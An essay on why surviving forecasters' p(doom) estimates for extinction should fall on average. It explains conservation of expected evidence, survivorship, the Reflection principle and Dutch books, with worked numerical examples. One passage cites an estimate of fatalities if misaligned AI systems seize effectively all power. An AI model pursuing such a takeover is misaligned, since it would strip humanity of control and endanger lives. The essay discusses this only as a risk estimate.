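# How survival shapes the record of extinction forecasts, and how to read a falling p(doom)

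## Why a forecaster should not expect their risk estimate to fall on average

P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The term seems to date from a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, and it came into wider use in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. AI researchers and executives now state their p(doom) in public, and some revise it as events unfold, producing a series of estimates over the years. Nobody can record an estimate after an extinction, so every series that anyone can read comes from a history in which the forecasters survived. This complicates reading a falling series as good news.

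### What the number refers to

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His estimate has a definite outcome and a horizon, the date by which the event must happen to count. Many public estimates lack one or both. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a figure that Axios repeated in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That estimate has no deadline and no clear threshold for which outcomes are bad enough to count. None of the estimates that Axios collected in *Here's how AI could kill us all* has a date. They range from 10%, the low end of the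 ranges given by Amodei and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, to 99.99%, given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

Forecasts differ in the outcome they cover as much as in their time horizon. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), people who give a p(doom) generally mean the probability of extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization, and they have no standard method for estimating it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish these outcomes in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* Extinction means that no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain. In an irreversible collapse, people may survive, but the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilization is permanently lost. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over civilization's direction and has no realistic way to regain it, though people could still live in comfort.

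The distinction between extinction and disempowerment affects the record of forecasts. A forecaster who correctly predicted disempowerment might still be around to revise the estimate to 100%, but one who correctly predicted extinction would not. Survival therefore filters a series of extinction estimates completely, but filters a series of disempowerment estimates only to the extent that disempowerment also silences the people who publish them. Some people consistently use the narrow meaning. The mathematician Timothy Gowers discusses only extinction by AI in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), and remarks that in some circles 30% within five years is not an extreme position. Others blur the line, as when Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's, warned of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)".

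A horizon can also shift without anyone mentioning it. "Within the next decade", written in September 2026, covers the years to September 2036. If Hubinger repeats the same words a year later, they cover the years to September 2037, so he is answering a different question. Estimates made at different times are comparable only if they concern the same outcome by the same calendar date. We write p0 for the probability a forecaster initially assigns to human extinction by some fixed date.

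### Conservation of expected evidence

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone with a 20% credence in extinction by 2100 thinks it is about as likely as drawing the only red ball from an urn of five balls. The conditional probability P(A | E) is the probability of a claim A, assuming that E is true. It equals P(A and E) divided by P(E), which is the share of E's probability in which A also holds. On the standard Bayesian account, a person who learns E and nothing else should change their credence in A to what P(A | E) was before they learned E.

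Suppose now that a forecaster is about to find out whether E is true. If A is true, it is true either together with E or without it, so

P(A) = P(A and E) + P(A and not-E)

P(A) = P(A | E) × P(E) + P(A | not-E) × P(not-E)

The first line splits A into two cases that cannot both occur. The second rewrites each case using the definition of conditional probability, which gives the law of total probability. The right-hand side is the average of the credences the forecaster might come to hold, each weighted by the chance of coming to hold it, and it equals the forecaster's present credence. With more than two possible findings, the sum has more terms but the argument is the same.

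Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). The essay opens with an example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how the courts reasoned. The courts took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, on the grounds that witches take care to appear virtuous. Under the rule, if either finding would raise the judges' credence in guilt, their credence was too low to begin with, and they should have raised it without waiting for the finding. Likewise, a forecaster who says they will be less worried at the end of next year, whatever happens in AI, should be less worried now.

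None of this prevents a forecaster from expecting a fall as the likeliest result. Take someone with a 20% credence that a certain disaster is coming, and a test that can come out alarming or reassuring. When the disaster is coming, the test is alarming two times in three. When it is not, the test is still alarming one time in four. Across 300 forecasts of this kind the results would typically look like this:

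| Test result | Disaster coming | No disaster | Total | Credence after the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40% |
| Reassuring | 20 | 180 | 200 | 10% |
| Before the test | 60 | 240 | 300 | 20% |

The forecaster starts at 20% and will move to 40% with probability 1/3 or to 10% with probability 2/3. Their estimate is twice as likely to fall as to rise, but the rise would be twice as large, so their expected estimate is still 1/3 × 40% + 2/3 × 10% = 20%.

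### A predictable direction and a predictable average

A rational person can sometimes predict which way their opinion will move, though people who know the rule often conclude that they never can. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing in 2023 about how beliefs on AI risk ought to change, gave the example of reading a newspaper for an election result. If you are 99% confident that Trump won, and you are about to open the paper that will settle it, you should be 99% sure that your confidence will rise to 100%. You can't move to 100% in advance, because there is a 1% chance that the paper will take you down to zero. The nearly certain gain of one percentage point balances the very unlikely loss of 99, so your expected confidence after reading is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99, the same as before.

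So a forecaster can be almost certain which way their estimate will move, even though the expected change is zero. Carlsmith thinks that in many situations people should expect evidence to move them towards what they already believe, because they think it is true. Someone who considers an AI catastrophe unlikely would then expect that they will probably grow calmer over the years.

That is only a tendency, and Carlsmith gives a counterexample that he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat and 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles downstream. If there is one, you think there is a 10% chance it is big enough to kill you, so your credence in dying is 8%. A mile down, you will see a sign if there is no waterfall. There is an 80% chance that you will see no sign and your credence in dying will rise to 10%, and a 20% chance that you will see the sign and it will drop to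 zero. So you will probably become more worried about something you still think is unlikely. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely, but disaster unlikely even if it arrives, is in a similar position.

Real forecasters break the rule, and Carlsmith suspects that he did. In a report on AI risk he had put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then at 65%. These figures implied that if such systems arrived he would, on average, put the danger at about 8%. But when he imagined actually facing machines that outstripped people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that, so he could foresee a higher average credence than his own numbers allowed. Soon afterwards he more than doubled his estimate. The rule is a standard for credences, and it would be naive to assume that any published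 series of estimates meets it, because mood and second thoughts move these numbers as well as evidence.

The rule also limits how likely a forecaster can think a large rise is. A consistent forecaster never thinks it more than 50% likely that their credence will later have doubled, or more than 10% likely that it will have grown tenfold. If the chance of doubling were higher than 50%, the average of their possible future credences would exceed their present one, even if every other possibility took them to zero. A halving can be much more likely than a doubling. A forecaster at 20% can consistently think there is an eight-ninths chance that they will later be at 10%, provided that they would be at 100% in the remaining ninth of cases.

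### Credence as a martingale

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value, given everything known now, equals its present value. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game. It goes up and down, but the gambler never has reason to expect more or less on average after the next round. A rational credence in a fixed claim is also a martingale. Since the expected change from each piece of news is zero, the expected change over any number of them is also zero.

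This does not determine how large or frequent the changes are. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa imagines a p(doom) that starts at 50% and moves up or down by one percentage point at a time until it reaches 0% or 100%. This takes 2,500 steps on average, because the final outcome has a variance of 0.5², or 0.25, and each step contributes 0.01², or 0.0001. Over ten years, that is between four and five changes a week. A commenter named Lawrence replied with the opposite extreme, in which a forecaster is at 50% because they think doom is equally likely to strike at any time in the next ten years and impossible afterwards. The only evidence they receive is whether doom has happened yet. Their weekly changes are then only about a tenth of a percentage point, with one large change if doom strikes. Kwa and Lawrence agreed that a capable forecaster is almost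 never in that situation, because relevant news keeps arriving.

Both patterns are martingales, but they would look very different on a chart. Under Kwa's assumptions, the forecaster sees rises and falls in equal measure until the outcome is nearly settled. Under Lawrence's, a living forecaster sees only falls, week after week for up to ten years. A single jump to 100% balances these falls, but it happens only in the histories where doom arrives, and if doom means extinction, no one survives to record it.

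### The outcome with no one to record it

The proof above holds even if nobody ever holds the later credence. Let A be extinction by 2100 and let E be extinction before the forecaster next records an estimate. Then P(A | E) is 1, and a forecaster can work that out today, weight it by the probability of E, and include it in the average. The average equals today's estimate because it includes that term. But if E happens, the forecaster never records the corresponding estimate, whereas the newspaper reader whose credence falls from 99% to zero is still alive to report it to a pollster.

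The usual method of holding forecasters to account has the same gap. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies how well experts predict, dealt with vague predictions by tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) observes that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of all humans.

Carlsmith touches on the problem but sets it aside. He writes that sceptics about AI risk should worry a little less with every moment in which superintelligent machines fail to appear, "anthropic effects aside". Anthropic effects arise because only the living make observations. In a series of extinction estimates, they remove the outcome in which the credence would have been highest, which lowers the average of the rest. The estimates of forecasters who are still alive at the next recording should therefore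 be below p0 on average, by an amount that depends on how likely extinction was in the meantime.

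## How leaving out extinction makes the surviving estimates fall

The rule that today's credence equals the average of tomorrow's possible credences also fixes how far below p0 the survivors' average should lie. The relevant news is whether extinction has happened by the time of the next recording. Let H be the chance, as the forecaster judges it at the start, that it will have happened by then. H is called the elapsed hazard. If extinction has happened, the credence that belongs in the average is 1, although nobody remains to hold it. Otherwise people are alive and record a new estimate, p1. So

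p0 = H × 1 + (1 − H) × (expected p1 among survivors)

Subtracting H from both sides and dividing by 1 − H gives

expected p1 among survivors = (p0 − H) / (1 − H)

The numerator is the part of the original danger that lies between the next recording and the final date. The denominator is the chance of reaching the next recording at all. Taking this result away from p0 gives the size of the fall:

expected fall = H(1 − p0) / (1 − H)

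Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of extinction by 2100 (p0) and a 1% chance that it comes before the next recording (H). The survivors' estimates should then average 0.19/0.99, or 19.2%. If H is 5%, they should average 0.15/0.95, or 15.8%, a fall of 4.2 percentage points. H can't be larger than p0, because an extinction before the next recording is also an extinction by 2100. If the two are equal, the forecaster has placed all the risk before the next recording, and the survivors' estimate should be zero.

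For a given H, the fall is smaller for forecasters who started with higher estimates. If H is 5%, a forecaster who starts at 50% should expect their estimate to fall by 2.6 points if they survive, while one who starts at 90% should expect a fall of only half a point.

The same calculation is routine in medicine, usually in terms of survival. The chance of surviving the whole period, given survival through the first part, is (1 − p0)/(1 − H). Zeng, Xue and colleagues (2024) applied it to 18,190 Americans with advanced colon cancer in *Conditional survival analysis and real-time prognosis prediction*. At the time of surgery, a patient's chance of dying within five years was 39.8%. In the first year, 11.4% died. For those who survived that year, the chance of dying in the remaining four was 32.1%, which matches the formula, and for those who survived four years, the chance of dying in the fifth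 was 8.6%. The risk fell because the survivors had already lived through part of the dangerous period and the patients who died in it were no longer in the average, so the fall doesn't show that the survivors had responded well to treatment.

### One thousand histories

Suppose 1,000 histories all look the same to the forecaster at the start, with p0 at 20% and H at 5%.

| What happens | Histories | Is there a record at the next recording? |
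|---|---|---|
| Extinction before the next recording | 50 | No |
| Extinction later, but by 2100 | 150 | Yes |
| No extinction by 2100 | 800 | Yes |

Of the 1,000 histories, 200 end in extinction by 2100, which is the original 20%. Only 950 have anyone alive to record a second estimate, and 150 of those end in extinction, so the correct average for them is 150/950, or 15.8%. In the other 50, extinction has already happened, so the correct credence is 100%. Including them brings the average back to 20%.

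The estimate can fall this way without AI becoming any safer, and without anyone in the 950 histories discovering anything about how to control AI systems or seeing one behave better than expected. The survivors' lower figure is still correct for them, because the extinctions that could have happened before the second recording are no longer ahead of them. But it would be wrong to read the whole 4.2-point fall as progress.

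Mathematicians know a much more general form of this effect. Mazzolo and Monthus (2022), in *Conditioning diffusion processes with killing rates*, study randomly moving particles that may be destroyed. The paths of particles that survive until a chosen time have an extra drift towards places where survival is more likely. Similarly, a credence in extinction that has no drift across all histories drifts downward when you keep only the histories with survivors.

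### Less danger in total, more in the next year

The psychologists Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, derived an equivalent formula for people who are looking for something that may not be there, or waiting for something that may not come. One of their examples is a bus stop late at night. You think there is a 60% chance that the buses are still running. If they are, one will come at some point between 11:30 and midnight, and it is equally likely to come in any five-minute interval. As you wait and no bus comes, your credences should change like this:

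| Time | Chance of a bus by midnight | Chance of a bus in the next five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 11:30 | 60% | 10% |
| 11:35 | 56% | 11% |
| 11:45 | 43% | 14% |
| 11:55 | 20% | 20% |

As the wait goes on, the bus becomes less likely to come at all but more likely to come in the next five minutes. People find this odd when they see the numbers, but they can feel both changes at once. Falk and colleagues describe a geneticist whose dean had said he might call between ten and eleven. By half past ten, the geneticist thought the call was becoming less likely, but he was also increasingly nervous about putting each new batch of fruit flies to sleep, because the call might interrupt him before he had examined them.

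A darker example comes from a Graham Greene novel, in which a rich man invites six guests to pull Christmas crackers from a barrel. Five contain cheques and the sixth may contain a bomb. If you initially think a bomb is 50% likely, your estimate should fall to 5/11, about 45%, after one harmless cracker. But the chance that the next cracker explodes rises from 1/12 to 1/11, because only five are left.

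For extinction, suppose the 20% covers the next ten years and is spread evenly at two points a year. Survivors' estimates should be 18.4% after one year, 11.1% after five and 2.4% after nine. Over the same nine years, the chance of extinction in the coming year rises from 2% to 2.4%. A survivor can therefore be right both to lower their p(doom) for a fixed date and to think next year more dangerous than last year. The fixed-date estimate also falls faster as the deadline approaches. In Lawrence's ten-year model from the comments on *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, the weekly fall averages about a tenth of a point, but it is about half the average in the first week and twice the average in the last.

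This effect depends on keeping the final date fixed. Suppose extinction had the same known probability every year, amounting to 20% per decade. A forecaster asked each year about "the next ten years" would always answer 20%, but if asked about extinction by the original date, they would answer 18.2% after one year.

### How much hazard a given fall requires

The formula can also be run backwards. If a forecaster's estimate has dropped from p0 to p1 and survival is supposed to be the only cause, then the elapsed hazard must have been

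H = (p0 − p1) / (1 − p1)

Solving p1(1 − H) = p0 − H for the elapsed hazard H gives H = (p0 − p1)/(1 − p1). A fall from 20% to 19% needs an elapsed hazard of 1.2%, a fall to 15% needs 5.9%, and a fall to 10% needs 0.1/0.9, or 11.1%.

That last figure requires 111 of the 200 extinctions in the thousand histories to come before the second recording, so the forecaster must have thought at the start that more than half of the danger up to 2100 lay between the two estimates. If the two estimates were a year apart, the forecaster must have seen a one-in-nine chance of extinction within that year. Some people who expect AI to become lethal very soon might have agreed with that, but it is inconsistent with believing that the danger lay mostly in the 2040s.

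Forecasters rarely say how their p(doom) is spread over time, so a reader usually has to guess H. It has to be the value the forecaster would have given at the start, and after an uneventful year people may well remember having been calmer than they were. Even a rough guess, though, limits how much of the fall survival can explain. If the forecaster would have put H at 1%, survival accounts for only 0.8 of the ten points. The rest must come from something else, such as reassuring evidence, a change of mind about old arguments, or a different understanding of the question. How much survival explains the changes in actual surveys depends on the values of H that their respondents would have accepted.

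### Forecasts of assassination

A forecast that someone will assassinate a political leader by a given date should fall in the same way for as long as the leader lives. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a rough probability. A commenter on *Somewhat against “just update all the way”*, a forum post about beliefs that drift slowly in one direction, remembered a constant downward trend in markets on whether Vladimir Putin would be assassinated by a given date.

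Anyone who looked only at that series would see a run of falls with nothing to balance them, as a survivor of the AI risk period does. But when an assassin succeeds, the traders and anyone who might want to study the prices are still alive. For example, a contract on whether Ayatollah Ali Khamenei would leave his post as Supreme Leader of Iran in 2025 ended at zero on December 31, after $11 million of trading on Polymarket, according to the trading records in Polycoach's *Khamenei out as Supreme Leader of Iran in 2025?*. Two months later an Israeli strike killed him. Newer contracts on his departure were open at the time, and Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026) reports that traders had put more than $115 million into one of them since mid-January. These contracts covered any way of leaving office, but they show that the same archive can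 hold both a year when the event didn't happen and the year when it did.

Even here, an exchange's rules can keep the jump to 100% out of the record. Kalshi, a rival exchange, has rules against profiting from a death. It told traders that it would settle its own Khamenei contract at the last price before his death was confirmed, according to Michigan Public's *Prediction market trader 'Magamyman' made $553,000 on death of Iran's supreme leader* (2026). Someone who used only those payouts would never see a 100%, but they could easily correct the series because they would know from the news that Khamenei had died.

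A large archive of questions about leaders would contain many such events. *Do Assassinations Change History?*, a research summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, counts 298 attempts on national leaders since 1875 in which the attacker discharged a weapon, 59 of which succeeded. Since 1950, assassins have killed a national leader in nearly two of every three years.

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 questions about different leaders, each with a starting credence of 20% and an elapsed hazard of 5%. At the second recording, about 50 of the leaders will be dead, and the credences for those will be 100%. The other 950 will average 15.8%. The average across all 1,000 is still 20%, so the researcher can conclude that the forecasts did not drift. They would find a fall only if they left out the questions about leaders who had died.

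Nobody can do the same for extinction, because the 50 series that ought to end at 100% do not exist. Collecting more forecasters doesn't help, because a thousand people estimating the risk of extinction in the same world will live or die together. Their series all come from a single history, which is always one of the 950. Collecting questions about different causes doesn't help either. An archive of forecasts about extinction by AI, engineered pandemics and asteroids contains no jumps to 100%, since any one of those events would have ended the archive.

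### Doom that leaves forecasters alive

Now let p0 and H refer to doom in the wider sense that includes permanent disempowerment, and let c be the fraction of dooms after which no forecaster can publish. With probability cH, doom occurs before the next recording and no one can publish. With probability (1 − c)H, doom occurs but people can still publish, and they record 100% if they recognise what has happened. With probability 1 − H, doom has not yet occurred, and the average credence is (p0 − H)/(1 − H), as before.

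To get the average over all the histories that leave a record, weight each credence by its probability and divide by the chance that there is a record:

[(1 − c)H × 1 + (1 − H) × (p0 − H)/(1 − H)] / (1 − cH) = (p0 − cH) / (1 − cH)

With p0 at 20%, H at 5% and c at 0.5, this gives 0.175/0.975, or 17.9%. In the thousand histories, 25 of the 50 early dooms leave a record, and those 25 entries of 100% raise the average from 15.8% to 17.9%. Setting c to 1 gives the original survival formula, while setting it to zero keeps the average at 20%, because every outcome then leaves a record.

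*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a rough guide to c. It estimates that if misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power, there is about a 25% chance of literal extinction, and the expected death toll is about half of the people then alive. Keeping humans alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources such systems could eventually reach, it argues, so even a very slight wish to do so might be enough. A reader who replied to the notes thought it only 10–15% likely that AI systems would care about people even "a little bit", which would make extinction much more probable.

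Neither figure gives c directly. The 25% includes extinctions up to 300 years after the takeover, and forecasters might keep publishing for some of that time. But people who survive a takeover may be unable to publish, or may not want to update a forecast. If c were 0.25, the recorded histories in the example would average 19.0%.

This wider average is of limited use to anyone reading p(doom) estimates today, because it includes histories in which doom has already happened and survivors have recorded it. A reader who knows that doom hasn't happened yet can rule those out as well, and should compare today's estimates with 15.8%, whatever the value of c. If c is below 1, some worlds contain a series of estimates that ends in a jump to 100%, but a reader in a world without doom still sees only series that fall.

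Neither formula would apply to a doom that people fail to notice, because both assume that survivors know whether doom has happened. Humanity might lose its influence gradually, with no agreed moment at which it was gone, and forecasters might go on publishing estimates of 10% or 15% long afterwards. Their records would look like those of people who had escaped doom.

### Estimates that rise among survivors

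The 15.8% is an average over survivors, and most of their estimates may be far from it. Suppose the news about AI is alarming in 200 of the 950 surviving histories, where the right estimate is 45%, and reassuring in the other 750, where it is 8%. Extinction then follows in 90 of the first group and 60 of the second, which gives the required total of 150. About a fifth of survivors should therefore more than double their estimate, even though survival has lowered the average. A commenter on *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* expected real forecasts of distant events to follow a similar pattern, declining steadily as the deadline approaches, with an occasional large rise.

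Some people, like the passenger in Grace's boat, should expect to become more worried. The post on slow drifts describes someone who thinks that AI will cause an apocalypse unless somebody first finds a way to make it safe, which could happen at any time. Each month without a solution leaves less time to find one, so their p(doom) rises slowly. It would fall sharply if a solution appeared. This is the reverse of the survival effect, except that everybody would be alive to record the sharp fall.

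Survival lowers the average estimate only if there was some risk to survive. Carlsmith gives an example, again from Katja Grace, of a long car journey planned for three o'clock that has a 10% chance of being cancelled. If there is a 1% chance of an accident when you go, your credence in the morning that you will have an accident that day is 0.9%. It climbs to 1% as three o'clock approaches and nothing stops you, then falls as you drive, reaching about 0.5% when half the danger is behind you. There is no risk of a crash before you set off, so H is zero until then and the survival formula predicts no fall on average. For a forecaster who thinks that only AI systems far more capable than today's could kill everyone, the years before such systems exist are like the morning, with no risk to survive, so a fall in the estimate during those years must have some other cause.

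## Whether a foreseeable fall breaks a rule of rational belief

A forecaster with a 20% credence in extinction by 2100 and an elapsed hazard of 5% can calculate today that their credence should average 15.8% at the next recording if they are alive then. Since they can already predict this fall, staying at 20% may seem irrational. Philosophers have argued for more than forty years about the Reflection principle, a rule that covers this situation.

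### The Reflection principle

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the principle in "Belief and the Will" (1984). Let P stand for your present credences, and let p1 be the credence in a claim A that you will hold at some later time. Then

P(A | p1 = x) = x

for every value x that you think p1 might take. If you learned today that tomorrow you will be 70% confident of rain on Sunday, and learned nothing else, you should be 70% confident now. You would be treating your later self as an expert who has seen everything you have seen and more.

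Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, gave a looser version that also covers people without exact probabilities. It says that your present opinion must lie within the range of opinions you think you may come to hold. In his example, a weather forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news, although under his own procedures the morning forecast will be below 20% whatever data come in overnight. Anyone who knows the procedures can tell that evening that they are defective.

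The extinction forecaster looks just as bad by this test. If all they will learn before the next recording is whether humanity is still alive, the only credence they can record then is 15.8%, and their present 20% lies outside that range.

### Later opinions that deserve no trust

*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) sorts the well-known exceptions to Reflection into six kinds. David Christensen imagined a drug that makes people 99% confident they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know you are about to take it, you shouldn't start believing now that you can fly. In William Talbott's example, you are eating spaghetti, but you know that you will eventually forget this dinner and remember only that you have spaghetti one night in ten. Your later credence that you ate spaghetti tonight will be 10%, but that gives you no reason to doubt now that you are eating it.

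Frank Arntzenius describes a stranger case. A coin flip decides whether you travel to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by sea, your escorts will replace your memories of the voyage with memories of mountains. So even if you go by the mountains, and are certain of it on the way, you will be only 50% sure once you arrive.

Briggs keeps the principle for people who are certain that they will respond correctly to true evidence, and adds a correction for everyone else:

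P(A | p1 = x) = x − D

Here D is the amount by which you expect x to exceed what your evidence will justify. Suppose you are 90% sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. He is so persuasive that if he tells you it was heads, you will be certain of it. If you learn now that you will become certain of heads, you should be only 95% confident of heads, because there is a 10% chance that he is guessing, and half of his guesses are wrong. D is the difference between 100% and 95%, or five percentage points.

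People may also grow used to a danger, which would make D negative. Suppose you expect that anyone alive at the next recording will have drifted down to 10%, although survival justifies a fall only to 15.8%. D is then −5.8 points, and if you learn that you will be at 10%, you should lower your estimate only to 15.8%. You can foresee a fall of ten points, of which 4.2 are justified by survival and 5.8 are a mistake caused by complacency.

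### What death does to the principle

Death differs from the drug and the forgotten dinner because, if you are alive at the next recording, you have learned something true, that humanity has survived so far, and have drawn the right conclusion from it. On Briggs's account, Reflection can hold for some values of x and fail for others. It holds for any value that you are certain you would reach only by responding correctly to true evidence, and 15.8% is such a value. If your later credence will be 15.8%, you will be alive to hold it, and 150 of the 950 histories in which you are alive, or 15.8%, end in extinction by 2100.

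The same is true when other news arrives as well. In the thousand histories, let the news about AI be alarming in 200 and reassuring in 750, as before:

| Forecaster's later credence | Histories | Extinct by 2100 | Share extinct | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 200 | 90 | 45% | 9 points |
| 8% | 750 | 60 | 8% | 6 points |
| None, because humanity is extinct | 50 | 50 | 100% | 5 points |
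| All histories | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 20 points |

Reflection holds in both rows where the forecaster has a later credence. A forecaster who learned that they would be at 45% should go to 45% now, and one who learned that they would be at 8% should go to 8%. But those two rows contribute only 15 points to the average. The missing five points are H, the chance that the forecaster will have no later credence. Van Fraassen derived the rule that a forecaster's present credence equals their expected later credence on the assumption that they are sure to have one.

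He also wrote that if you believe you will be dead or in a coma at the later date, you satisfy the principle vacuously, because you will have no opinion to defer to. In a note he added that people usually can't rule out losing their minds, and that he would not count what they said in that state as their opinions. If we treat possible extinction the same way, the forecaster at 20% still violates his version of the principle about ranges. That version needs a further condition, that your chance of having a later opinion doesn't depend on whether the claim is true.

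An ordinary risk of dying meets that condition. Suppose a forecaster has a 5% chance of a fatal heart attack before the next recording, and no extinction can happen before then. The heart attack is equally likely in histories that end in extinction and in those that don't, so the forecaster's later credences, averaged over the histories in which they live, are still 20%. The survivors' average falls only when the forecaster would be killed by the event they were forecasting.

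### The outside observer's record

A hypothetical observer who outlives humanity starts with the same credences as the forecaster, receives the same news, and records 100% if humanity dies out. Those entries of 100% bring the expected next entry back to 20%, so the observer's series is a martingale under the credences the two share at the start. It remains a martingale as those credences are updated. In the earlier case, where a 20% risk is spread evenly over ten years, the survivors are at 18.4% after one year. They see a 2.0% chance of extinction in the coming year and know they will be at 16.7% if they live through it. The observer's next entry should therefore average 18.4%, the survivors' current estimate.

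The series that living people record should fall on average whenever there is some danger to survive, so it is a supermartingale (a series that can be expected to fall or stay level, but never to rise) rather than a martingale. The living forecaster and the observer agree on every number while both are writing, and differ only in the histories where the forecaster stops writing.

The observer has to write 100% in the 50 histories where humanity has died out, and other ways of filling in the missing forecasts don't work. Kalshi's rule for the Khamenei contract, for example, was to repeat the last figure from before the death. An archive of extinction forecasts that followed this rule would enter 20% in those histories, and its average would be 16%.

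### Lowering the estimate in advance

A forecaster who moved to 15.8% today, because every later self who exists will be there, would be counting survival as evidence before it has happened. Carlsmith writes that people can learn what a terminal diagnosis would teach them, about how short and precious life is, before they see the scans. But those people already know that they will die, whereas the forecaster thinks humanity is only 95% likely to survive until the next recording.

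Briggs takes a closer case from Luc Bovens. A scientist at a small-town university believes she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but she knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs accepts that she should be less confident now, as long as she expects the later evidence to be true and not misleading. Many people feel instead that she should stand by her hypothesis until the contrary evidence turns up. I think some readers of extinction forecasts probably have this sort of case in mind.

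The scientist will be around whether or not the doubts arrive, so her possible later credences cover every outcome, but the extinction forecaster will have no later credence if extinction happens.

Lowering the estimate early also leads to a contradiction. Suppose the forecaster moves to 15.8% but still sees a 5% chance of extinction before the next recording (H). By the survival formula, survivors should then be at 11.4%, so the same reasoning has the forecaster move to 11.4% now, then to 6.7%, then to 1.8%. Extinction by 2100 would then be less likely than extinction before the next recording, which is impossible. The forecaster could stop the slide by cutting H to zero, but that would treat the coming period as perfectly safe without evidence. Anyone deciding how much to spend on precautions today would then be ignoring the most urgent quarter of the danger.

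A puzzle about a cable installer shows how tempting the mistake is. He will come sometime between 8 and 4, and you have to bet on whether he comes before or after noon, which are equally likely. But if you bet on the morning, there is sure to be a time after 8 when he hasn't come and you wish you had bet on the afternoon. *Avoiding Certain Frustration, Reflection, and the Cable Guy Paradox* discusses the principle that you shouldn't take an option if you are certain that a rational later self will prefer the other one, unless that is true of both options. If you followed this principle, you would bet on the afternoon.

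Yet the afternoon is no more likely than the morning. If you are still waiting at 9, your credence in a morning visit should be 3/7, or 43%. But there was a one-in-eight chance that he would have come by then, which would have raised your credence to 100%, so the average is still 50%. The case for lowering an extinction estimate is weaker than the case for betting on the afternoon, because someone who bets on the morning is certain to be around to regret it for a while, but a forecaster may not survive to lower the estimate.

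### Whether a bookmaker could profit

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person considers fair individually but that together guarantee them a loss. Van Fraassen illustrates the idea with a boy who values a block at three marbles today and knows that in a year he will value a marble at three blocks. Today he will swap three marbles for one block, and next year he will give nine blocks to get the three marbles back, leaving him eight blocks poorer.

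Carlsmith describes a similar trap for people who don't take AI risk seriously until they see it. Someone expects to put doom at 20% if the next model turns out to be frighteningly capable, so they agree to sell, in that case, a ticket for $30 that pays $100 on doom. The model turns out to be that capable, but they now put doom at 50%, so they have to sell a ticket they value at $50 for $30.

Philosophers disagree about what a loss like this proves. According to Briggs, the bets against someone who violates Reflection may show only self-doubt, and the person may be right to suspect that they will reason badly later. *Diachronic Dutch Books* objects that Briggs's test for coherence is too strict and classes some people as incoherent when they merely doubt themselves. Van Fraassen himself had stopped relying on betting arguments by 1995. The dispute would matter here only if a bookmaker could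 be sure of winning against the extinction forecaster.

Assume first that bets can be settled after an extinction, perhaps by the outside observer, and that both parties care about the result. A ticket pays $100 if humanity dies out by 2100. The forecaster thinks $20 is a fair price today and, if alive at the next recording, will think $15.79 is fair. The bookmaker sells them the ticket now and plans to buy it back then:

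| At the next recording | Histories | Bookmaker's result in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity is alive | 950 | Gains $4.21 | +$4,000 |
| Humanity is extinct | 50 | Loses $80 | −$4,000 |

The bookmaker will probably make a little money but may lose a lot, and on average breaks even. Insuring against the loss would use up the entire gain of $4.21. To avoid losing money in any of the 1,000 histories, the bookmaker would need a side bet that pays $84.21 on an early extinction, and at the forecaster's odds of 5% that bet costs $4.21.

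If nobody can settle a bet after an extinction, the ticket never pays anyone. A forecaster who understands this won't pay $20 for it, now or later, so there is no falling price to exploit. A forecaster who bought it for $20 anyway and sold it back at $15.79 would lose $4.21 in every history where people survive. But the mistake would be buying a worthless ticket, and keeping it would lose them the full $20.

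People who bet real money on the end of the world get round this by paying the pessimist first, so that the pessimist can spend the money before the predicted end. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan reports that he has paid Greg Colburn $250. Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by January 1, 2030. Yudkowsky accepted the same terms in 2017.

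A bookmaker could try to use this kind of bet against the forecaster. Ignoring interest, a forecaster at 20% will accept $80 today in return for a promise to pay $100 in 2100 if humanity is still alive. If the forecaster survives and lowers their estimate to 15.8%, they will pay $84.21 to be released from the promise. The bookmaker gains $4.21 in each of the 950 histories with survivors. In each of the other 50, the bookmaker loses $80, which the forecaster could spend before extinction. The bookmaker's total gains and total losses are again $4,000 each.

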